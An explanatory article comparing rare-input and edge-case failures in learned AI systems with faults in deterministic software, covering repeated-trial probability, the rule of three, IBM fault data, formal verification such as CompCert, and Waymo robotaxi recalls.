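# Rare inputs and edge-case failures in AI systems, compared with deterministic software

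## Rare inputs and how repetition turns them into expected events

An edge case is an input or situation far from those a system's makers designed it for, trained it on or tested it with. In engineering, the term usually means an extreme of operation, such as a loudspeaker at full volume or a booking system on February 29. It has a wider sense in artificial intelligence (AI), where most systems learn their behaviour from examples, so what is unusual depends on which examples their makers collected. Such a system can do well on typical inputs and still fail on edge cases. If it takes many steps or serves many users, it will encounter edge cases often, even if each one is rare.

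In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on self-driving cars, Philip Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, whether or not people find it rare. Examples include a heavy parka in summer and, if the company kept its test drives away from construction zones, a construction worker's bright vest. In some edge cases, only the combination of ordinary things is unusual. For example, a person might have a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may contain very few scenes that show this difference.

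The long tail consists of the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the input a system receives. On a graph of kinds of input by frequency, a few common kinds form a peak at one end and the rest form a long, low tail. Koopman compares the problem to learning a lottery's payoffs from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million but matters most to the players. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile and similarly important.

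### Written rules and learned rules

Deterministic software follows written rules that give the same output whenever the input and internal state are the same. A probabilistic AI system learns its behaviour from examples, and people judge it by measured rates, such as 98% correct on a set of test questions. Its outputs may also depend on a random draw. This randomness is the most visible difference between the two, but engineers can remove nearly all of it.

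A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampler then picks a token using a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the output is deterministic once an operator fixes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the input text, the sampling procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment.

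A language model can answer the same request differently because of how the server does its arithmetic. At "temperature" zero the sampler always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should agree. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes an experiment in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A busy server changes the order depending on how many other users' requests it is processing. When the model ran with code that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

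This repeatability used to make systems much slower. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) described deterministic running as largely confined to debugging and verification, probably for that reason. By August, *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had presented a scheduling method that processed 15% to 324% more text per second than the fixed-order code, with a proof that a prompt and a random seed always yield the same tokens regardless of who else is using the server. The guarantee applies to a single configuration of model, hardware and software, and it doesn't cover anything outside the model. An agent, meaning an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on the results, reads web pages and databases that change between runs even when the seed stays the same.

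A system that always gives the same output for the same input can still give the wrong output every time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B, by running each prompt 100 times at each setting. The model's estimated reliability on safety prompts was about 92.4% at temperature 1 and about 94.6% at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature removed less than a third of the failures.

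The more important difference is that nobody wrote the rule a neural network applies to an unusual input, and nobody can reliably work it out from the weights. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes a fault in conventional code that made a robot arm windmill dangerously when testers sent it "infinity" as a joint angle. A programmer can find the line that accepts the value, see why it misbehaves, and add a check that covers every infinite value. Koopman's team also found that an early machine-learning system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. No line of code made the system overlook people in yellow, so developers could not fix the problem by correcting one. They can add examples and retrain the system, but then they have to measure whether the problem is gone and whether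 another has appeared.

Large conventional programs are also too large to read in full, and many of their faults appear only under rare conditions, so they differ from AI systems in degree. Still, people who can inspect a program's rule can sometimes determine what it will do on inputs that were never tested. If they have to rely on measured failure rates instead, they know least about the inputs that tests rarely include.

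### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A rare input is a situation that seldom occurs, however the system responds to it. A rare output is a response that the system seldom gives to a fixed input, so people find it only by repeating that input many times. Either can cause a failure without the other. For example, a system may give a terrible answer to an everyday question once in 10,000 attempts and the same answer to a strange question every time.

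Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured rare outputs by repeatedly putting 313 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to five openly available models that had undergone safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always taking the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may be error by the automated grader that decided which answers were harmful, since one misjudged answer in 10,000 is enough to add a request to the count. But the rise seems too large for grading errors to explain most of it.

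Many rare outputs do no harm. In the Feynman experiment, the 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In an agent, though, a difference of one token can lead to a different search query or command, and everything after it may change.

In medicine, models have shown the opposite pattern, failing consistently on a few inputs. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that the worst errors were concentrated in a small set of clinical questions on which many models chose the same undesirable answer. On several of these questions, the high-risk error rate averaged above 60% across six ways of running the models, including some that let them look up documents. Asking the same model such a question again gives little protection, and asking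 a different model may give false reassurance, since the two are likely to agree on the wrong answer.

Testers need different methods for finding rare inputs and rare outputs. Asking one question 10,000 times exposes rare outputs to that question but doesn't test any others. A tester who instead asks 10,000 different questions once each covers more inputs, but will miss most failures that occur once in thousands of attempts. The wording of an input also affects how rare an output is. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

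### The chance of at least one event

Let p be the probability that a single step brings some event, such as a rare input or a harmful output. The probability that the step passes without the event is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all n steps pass without it is the product of n such factors, (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one event is whatever remains:

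P(at least one event in n steps) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of events is simply n × p. When n × p is small the two figures almost coincide, and as it grows they separate, because a probability cannot pass 100% while a count has no ceiling. For an event with p = 1 in 10,000:

| Steps (n) | Expected events (n × p) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
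| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Suppose an agent needs 200 steps for a task, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a rare event. The agent has about a 2% chance of meeting the event during the task, so someone who watches a few tasks will probably never see it. If a company runs 10,000 such tasks a day, the agent takes two million steps and the expected number of events is 200. The chance per step hasn't changed, but the company should now plan for about 198 affected tasks every day, since a few tasks will meet the event more than once. How many of them fail depends on how the agent responds. If the event is a rare input that the agent handles correctly half the time, about 100 tasks fail.

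Angell and colleagues correctly conclude that a model receiving a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average. The probability of at least one on a given day is about 63%, since roughly 37% of days have none and some have two or three. Their footnote equates the average with this probability. People often make the same mistake of treating an expected count of one as certainty.

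The formula is only as accurate as its assumption of independence. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents by multiplying a measured failure rate by the number of queries. It states the assumption and calls the result a first-order approximation. The expected count is the more robust of the two quantities because it depends only on the average rate being right, and dependence between steps doesn't change it. Dependence can, however, completely change how the events are spread.

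Suppose the rare input in the agent example is a customer record in an odd format. One customer in 10,000 has such a record, and an agent handling that customer encounters it at all 200 steps. The rate per step is still 1 in 10,000 and the company still has 200 events a day, but they now all occur in one task out of 10,000. A shared cause can also produce many events at once across machines. For example, a power cut can put a whole fleet of robotaxis into the same unfamiliar situation in the same minute. The rate per step, p, may also drift as a task goes on, which matters for agents on long tasks.

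### How rare inputs come to dominate failures

A small share of inputs can cause most of a system's failures if the system handles them much worse than the rest. Suppose that 1% of inputs belong to rare kinds on which a system fails half the time, and that it fails on only 0.1% of the other 99%. Over a million inputs:

| Kind of input | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |
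| Rare | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 5,990 |

The rare 1% of inputs accounts for 5,000 of the 5,990 failures, or about 83%, so most failures would remain even if the system handled every common input perfectly. A test set containing only common inputs would show a failure rate of 0.1%, about a sixth of the rate users would experience.

These numbers are invented, and you would have to measure a real system to know whether rare inputs cause most of its failures. If the system failed on 5% of the rare inputs instead of half, they would cause 500 failures, about a third of the total, and common inputs would cause the other 990.

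If the rare 1% were a single kind of input, developers could collect examples of it and train on them. This is much harder when the 1% is a long tail of many different kinds. Koopman's 2018 slides illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. Suppose first that there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The test meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The test still produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every one is of a different kind, so the engineers see only about 1% of the kinds that exist. After they fix those, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million. Because the total number of failures is about the same in both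 cases, the engineers would have to count how often each kind repeats to tell which case they were in.

### What a test without failures can establish

Testers often report that they saw no failures. The formula for repetition, run backwards, gives the most that they can infer. If the true failure rate is p, a system gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

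(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A run of 300 trials without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and for a rate below 1 in a million, about 3 million.

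Medical researchers have long used the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. If an event doesn't occur in n cases, the rule gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on its rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns against concluding from zero detected events that a treatment is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as an age band. For rare inputs, the subgroup bound is much looser than the overall one. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen inputs with no failures bounds the overall failure rate at 0.1%. If 1% of inputs are rare, the test included only about 30 of them, so the bound for rare inputs is about 3/30, or 10%. A system that fails on one rare input in 20 would pass all 30 about a fifth of the time.

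The bound applies only to the population the testers sampled. If a model answers one prompt 10,000 times without a bad answer, the upper bound on its rate of bad answers is 0.03% for that prompt only. Published results often omit the information needed to calculate even this bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from AI developers and found that they counted different things. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A "0%" reported without the number of trials might not even mean zero events, because a small enough rate rounds down to 0%.

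Very low failure rates are hard to test for because the number of trials is limited. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed limit on the number of independent trials, there is a true failure rate below which a clean result is no longer informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For example, in 1,000 trials, a system that fails once in a million attempts passes cleanly 99.9% of the time, and one that fails ten times as often passes cleanly 99.0% of the time, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart.

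### Why an average score is not enough

Most benchmarks for AI systems report the average share of tasks that a system gets right. In the example with 1% rare inputs, the score is 99.4%. Eliminating every failure on the rare inputs would remove five-sixths of all failures but raise the score only to 99.9%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that developers also train models to minimise an average, the expected loss (error) over the training data, so a rare failure can look negligible in training and become a near certainty in large-scale use.

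An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that always fails the same ten tasks out of a hundred and an agent that fails every task one time in ten both average 90%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises accuracy scores for this reason. The operator of the first agent can give those ten tasks to a person, while a second attempt will usually succeed with the other agent, provided someone notices that the first attempt failed.

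An error rate alone does not show how severe the errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used an AI judge to grade the severity of errors that openly available models made on a set of test questions, then scaled the counts to a million queries. The scaled counts of errors it calls catastrophic were roughly 53,000 to 63,000 for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and about 3,000 for Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-4-Maverick. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise score well.

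In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing alone would have to cover three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, without such an error to support that figure. Aviation regulators also require flight-critical software to run deterministically, and they require explicit analysis of how a system can fail. Engineers can do much of that analysis on rules that someone wrote down, but they have far less to work from when the rules are learned.

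## Rare faults in conventional software

Rare inputs cause failures in conventional software as well as in AI systems. A fault is a mistake in a program's code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results when an input reaches the mistake. In deterministic software, a fault causes a failure every time the same input meets the same internal state, so if a fault seldom causes failures, the inputs or states that trigger it must be rare. Field data from IBM suggest that mature programs contain a great many faults of this kind.

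### Faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of nine of IBM's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce his results in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*. Adams traced every failure report over several years to its origin and estimated how often each fault caused a failure per year of running time. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that he could make these estimates because IBM charged customers by machine usage and so kept records of it, while most collections of fault reports give no measure of use. The longest estimated times between failures were thousands of years, longer than any single machine had run, so Adams calculated them by treating the failures from each fault as a random process with its own rate.

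| Average running time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The share of failures in the last column is calculated from the other two columns. Dividing each share of faults by the time between failures gives the relative number of failures per year, and these numbers are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The pattern hardly varied between the nine products, with the rarest class containing between 31% and 34% of the faults in each.

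About a third of the faults would each cause one failure in 5,000 years of running, and the two rarest classes make up 61.6% of faults but only 2.9% of failures. Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should draw their inputs in proportion to real use, because such tests first find the faults that cause the most failures. They were promoting a development method built around this kind of testing, but their argument is sound for a typical user. It is weaker where failures differ greatly in severity, because a misprinted page and a crashed aircraft each count as one failure. It is also based on how often a single user would see a failure. If 10,000 machines run a program continuously, one of the 5,000-year faults causes about two failures a year among them.

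Even the most frequent class of fault, in the bottom row of the table, causes a failure only once in 19 months of running, during which a mainframe computer handles a huge number of inputs. Earlier testing and use had presumably removed the faults that everyday inputs trigger. Nearly all the failures in Adams's data therefore come from rare inputs, and the classes in the table range from rare to extremely rare. The data set is old and, as Jones says, tiny, but it remains one of the few public ones that include usage.

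### Failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing

When a program has a long tail of rare faults, testing becomes less productive as it continues. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so developers remove them first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less.

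In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a test of flight-control software would have to last. They first explain why software can have a failure rate even though code doesn't wear out and is, in one sense, simply correct or incorrect. The outside world supplies its inputs in an unpredictable order, so failures arrive at random. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is the formula for repeated steps with n = Kt.

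Butler and Finelli take as their requirement a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the program receives 360,000 inputs per flight, so it may fail on no more than about 2.8 in every 10^15. The average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
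|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that fault-tolerant flight systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure would also be weak evidence, so a convincing test would take even longer.

Engineers cannot avoid most of this time by measuring how fast a program improves as they fix it and projecting the trend forward. *Software reliability*, a report on an experiment with repeated runs, found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line with the number of errors corrected. Butler and Finelli extended such a line for a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of correction. To meet the flight requirement, its developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the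 other five programs in the same data, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line stays straight far beyond anything anyone has measured.

The conclusion depends on how often a program has to act. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 1.3 years. A flight controller acts ten times a second, and testers can't change that rate.

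Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result from the opposite direction, by asking what an observer should predict after a perfect test. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without one is then:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. It must run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of surviving another billion. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can predict more, but the prediction then rests mostly on those reasons rather than on the test. A development method's good record is a weak reason for such trust. If the method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in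 all n of its past uses, the same kind of calculation gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that it will do so again, or about 92% after ten successes.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their 1993 argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that faster computers now allow far longer simulated tests. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks each answer is correct. Reliability requirements had also risen. The protection system of one British nuclear plant design had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for an earlier plant.

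All these calculations use only a program's inputs and outputs. They therefore apply equally to a neural network, and the rule of three gives the same bound for either. To justify trusting code more than a learned model, engineers have to examine how the program works internally.

### Inputs that a program handles in the same way

Suppose a program charges one price for parcels up to 2 kg and another for heavier ones. A tester who reads the code can see that it handles parcels of 0.5 kg and 1.5 kg identically, so they can check one weight from each group and then the weights on either side of 2 kg, where programmers often make mistakes. Software engineers call these groups equivalence classes. With these classes, a few tests can cover a huge number of inputs, including ones that no customer has ever supplied.

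Testers who divide inputs into classes have to choose the right classes. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its software failed to convert a number because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than the earlier Ariane 4's. A tester who treated all plausible velocities as one class would have missed the fault. But an engineer could have found the conversion's limit by reading the code and compared it with the planned flight path.

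A software fault may appear only when several inputs take particular values together. A program with 20 inputs of 10 possible values each has 10^20 combinations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions real failures require, using 329 error reports from a large scientific data system at NASA and earlier studies of other software. No failure needed more than six conditions, and most needed only one or two. For example, among the 109 US medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing every pair of settings would have exposed the flaw in 97%, and the most complex failure needed four conditions.

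This finding greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Choosing four of the 20 inputs and a value for each gives 4,845 × 10^4, or about 48 million, combinations to cover. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations at once. In theory 10,000 tests could be enough, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. If no fault needs more than four conditions, those 20,000 tests would find the same faults as all 10^20 possible tests.

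The same data help explain how a fault can be extremely rare and still easy to find. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that brought down the network and disabled the ship. The failure required only one condition, which seldom occurred in normal use. A systematic tester who deliberately tries the unusual value may find, on the first day, a fault that users would meet once in 5,000 years.

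This evidence may leave out some rare faults, because people can only analyse failures that somebody has noticed, and a fault that needs ten conditions at once might never have caused one. Of the 342 recalls in the medical data, 233 lacked the detail needed to count conditions. Most real inputs also have far more than ten values, so testers have to group the values into equivalence classes before combining them. The method works less well if a failure depends on the order of events, as in the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex sequence of events left critical processes waiting for one another. Even so, the finding has held up over a much larger sample. NIST's *Our Research Program* describes thousands of failure reports in which all or nearly all failures involved at most six variables.

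Testers get much less help of this kind with learned models. A camera image has millions of pixel values, almost none of which means anything alone. Testers can describe scenes with a short list of conditions, such as rain, darkness and a pedestrian in yellow, and test every pair. But the model receives only the pixels, and it may recognise one pedestrian in yellow in the rain and miss another because of a difference that nobody thought to list. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will handle other images that fit the same description.

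Conventional software can behave very differently on similar inputs, and Littlewood and Strigini list these sudden jumps among the main reasons why software is hard to validate. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 39, but a program that works for 40 may crash at 39. A neural network can also change its answer abruptly after a tiny change in the input. Jumps in code are easier to find because programmers wrote most of them down, as comparisons and limits that a tester can look up. A network's jumps come from the combined effect of its weights, so testers generally have to discover them by trying inputs or running a search.

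### Repairing a fault

When a deterministic program fails, an engineer who has recorded the input and state can reproduce the failure by running the program again. Some failures are still hard to reproduce, usually because they depend on timing. In data from Kuhn and colleagues, failures in products already on the market took fewer conditions to trigger than failures in a system still under development. They had expected hard-to-reproduce faults to be typical of finished products, since developers should already have removed the simple ones.

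Engineers can make a language model repeat its answers exactly, as conventional code can, but they can't repair it in the same way. When they change a faulty line of code, they can see exactly which other parts of the program use it. A neural network has no such line, and the weights that produced a wrong answer also help produce right answers to other inputs. Retraining changes many of these weights slightly, so improving a system's response to pedestrians in yellow can also alter its response to a traffic cone.

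The best evidence that repairs to code can cause damage elsewhere again comes from Adams. According to Cobb and Mills, he found that most of the failures he traced came from attempts to fix earlier ones. This finding supported their own argument that programmers should reason about their code instead of debugging it. Adams himself judged that, for most faults discovered after long use, a typical customer should install a fix only after running into the problem. Littlewood and Strigini take a stricter view for safety-critical systems, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Engineers who want to be sure of a fix have to run the program for a long time afterwards, much as developers of a learned model have to test it again after retraining.

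So a repair to one line of code may affect other parts of the program, but engineers can compare the old and new versions, list the parts that depend on the changed line and concentrate their tests there. Developers of a learned model have no such list after retraining. They can avoid retraining by adding ordinary code around the model, for example to block an output or refuse a command. Such a repair is as local as any other change to code.

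Adams could sort software faults by how often each one caused trouble because each had a location in the code and a fix. For a learned model, researchers can count failures and group similar ones, but they can't determine as precisely how many faults caused them. A table like Adams's would therefore depend heavily on how they chose the groups.

### Proof over all inputs

For some programs, engineers can replace testing with a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. They state formally what the program should do, then prove that the code does it, usually with a computer checking each step. Because the proof doesn't rely on a sample of inputs, it covers an input that arrives once in 5,000 years as fully as one that arrives every second.

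A well-known example is CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its proof establishes that the translation preserves the program's meaning. The computer scientist John Regehr and his colleagues tested it by generating random C programs and passing each one to several compilers. If the resulting programs behaved differently, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, the team found mistakes in all 11 compilers it tested and reported 325 errors, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, which much of the software industry relies on.

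"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" also reports errors in CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. Version 1.6 mistranslated a comparison between −1 and a true-or-false value, and the researchers found five similar errors. All six were in the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not cover. Two others arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a 16-bit limit on the number in a certain instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions with numbers that didn't fit. CompCert's main developer extended the proof in response to the first six errors. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong translations. CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they found no errors in the stage that rearranges and optimises code.

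Every wrong translation the team found in CompCert came from a part the proof did not cover or from an assumption the proof relied on. Regehr advises anyone who wants more confidence in CompCert to check that its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right. Littlewood and Strigini had made the more general point that a proof concerns a description of a product, which may not match the product itself. In 2011 they also complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. They had been more pessimistic in 1993, when they wrote that no problem was yet small and well understood enough for proof to give practically complete assurance. CompCert suggests that proof can come close to this for a well-specified task.

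Random testing later had some success without a proof of correctness. In July 2019, Regehr ran a million new tests on LLVM overnight and found no errors, partly because developers had already fixed so many. But random programs from one generator resemble each other, so they may seldom or never trigger the errors that remain. A clean run supports conclusions only about the kind of program that the generator produces.

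Engineers can also prove some properties of neural networks. Many networks are made of units that each output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. A network with n units can have up to 2^n such cases, so verification programs calculate bounds that rule out many cases together and check the rest separately. Verification generally becomes harder as networks grow. If a network has only a few numerical inputs, such as speeds and angles, and engineers can state the requirement in those terms, a proof can cover a whole region of operation. For image recognition, a typical proof shows that no slight change in pixel brightness can alter the label on one particular photograph. The proof covers more images than anyone could test, but they are all nearly identical to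 the original.

CompCert's developers could base their proof that the compiler is correct on the written definitions of C and the processor. To prove that a car recognises pedestrians, engineers would need a formula that defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, which is largely why developers train networks on examples. Better proof methods and faster computers can make larger networks easier to analyse, but they don't provide the formula.

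### Software that is too large to read

This comparison arguably makes conventional software look easier to test than it is. An operating system or a web browser contains millions of lines of code written by thousands of people, and it depends on other programs that its developers have never read. Nobody could list all its equivalence classes, and few such systems come with a proof of correctness. Like AI developers, their developers rely on running many tests, releasing the product and collecting reports of failures. Kuhn and colleagues also describe an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe and was difficult to test even though people had written its rules. Testing all pairs of inputs caught more than 80% of the errors in some of its planning software, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces.

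The reply is right about most commercial software, so it is too simple to say that people understand programs but not models. It is less convincing about the parts where a rare failure would be most dangerous, because engineers can choose to keep those parts small. Littlewood and Strigini note that safety software ranges from vast air traffic control systems to nuclear protection systems that could in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. Engineers can read such a small program in full, test its boundaries and perhaps prove it correct, even if the software around it is large.

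Developers can also put a small conventional program around a learned model. A few lines of code can stop a car from exceeding a set speed, or an agent from deleting files outside one folder, and they work on rare inputs as well as common ones. But such code can only enforce a rule that someone can write. No one can write a short rule that distinguishes a road worker holding a stop sign from a pedestrian with a hand on a stop sign's pole, so for that judgement the car depends on the learned model and on what its developers have been able to measure.

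## Robotaxis and the closed freeway lane

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, meet rare situations on public roads, where other people can see what they do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest fleet in the United States. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over stopped school buses, flooded roads, police hand signals and, twice, closed freeway lanes. Waymo owns all the cars, so it carries out recalls by sending them new software or changing where and when they may drive. The filings include the dates of each failure and repair, so readers can check what happened after the repair.

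### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped correctly but drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to an interaction between two parts of its software. One part kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. The other predicted what other road users would do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated August 20, 2025. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and moved off to clear the road.

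The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus dates from September 22. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it had one press report, from Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that other such incidents had probably happened already, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The agency was right, as Waymo later counted 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, though no collisions.

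Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said its recent fixes were sufficient when it announced the recall, and it declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November software could not have prevented this failure, because the mistake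 was made by a person Waymo had assigned to help with doubtful cases.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and a much lower rate over a longer period could still produce most of the incidents. Outsiders can't calculate the rates because NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny repeats this claim in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) but could not verify it.

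### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. The software had recognised the rare input but did not handle it safely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

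The closed-lane failures began in the same month. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. On April 11 and 19, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for ongoing construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both.

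Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognised construction zones better, weighed them more heavily against other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25.

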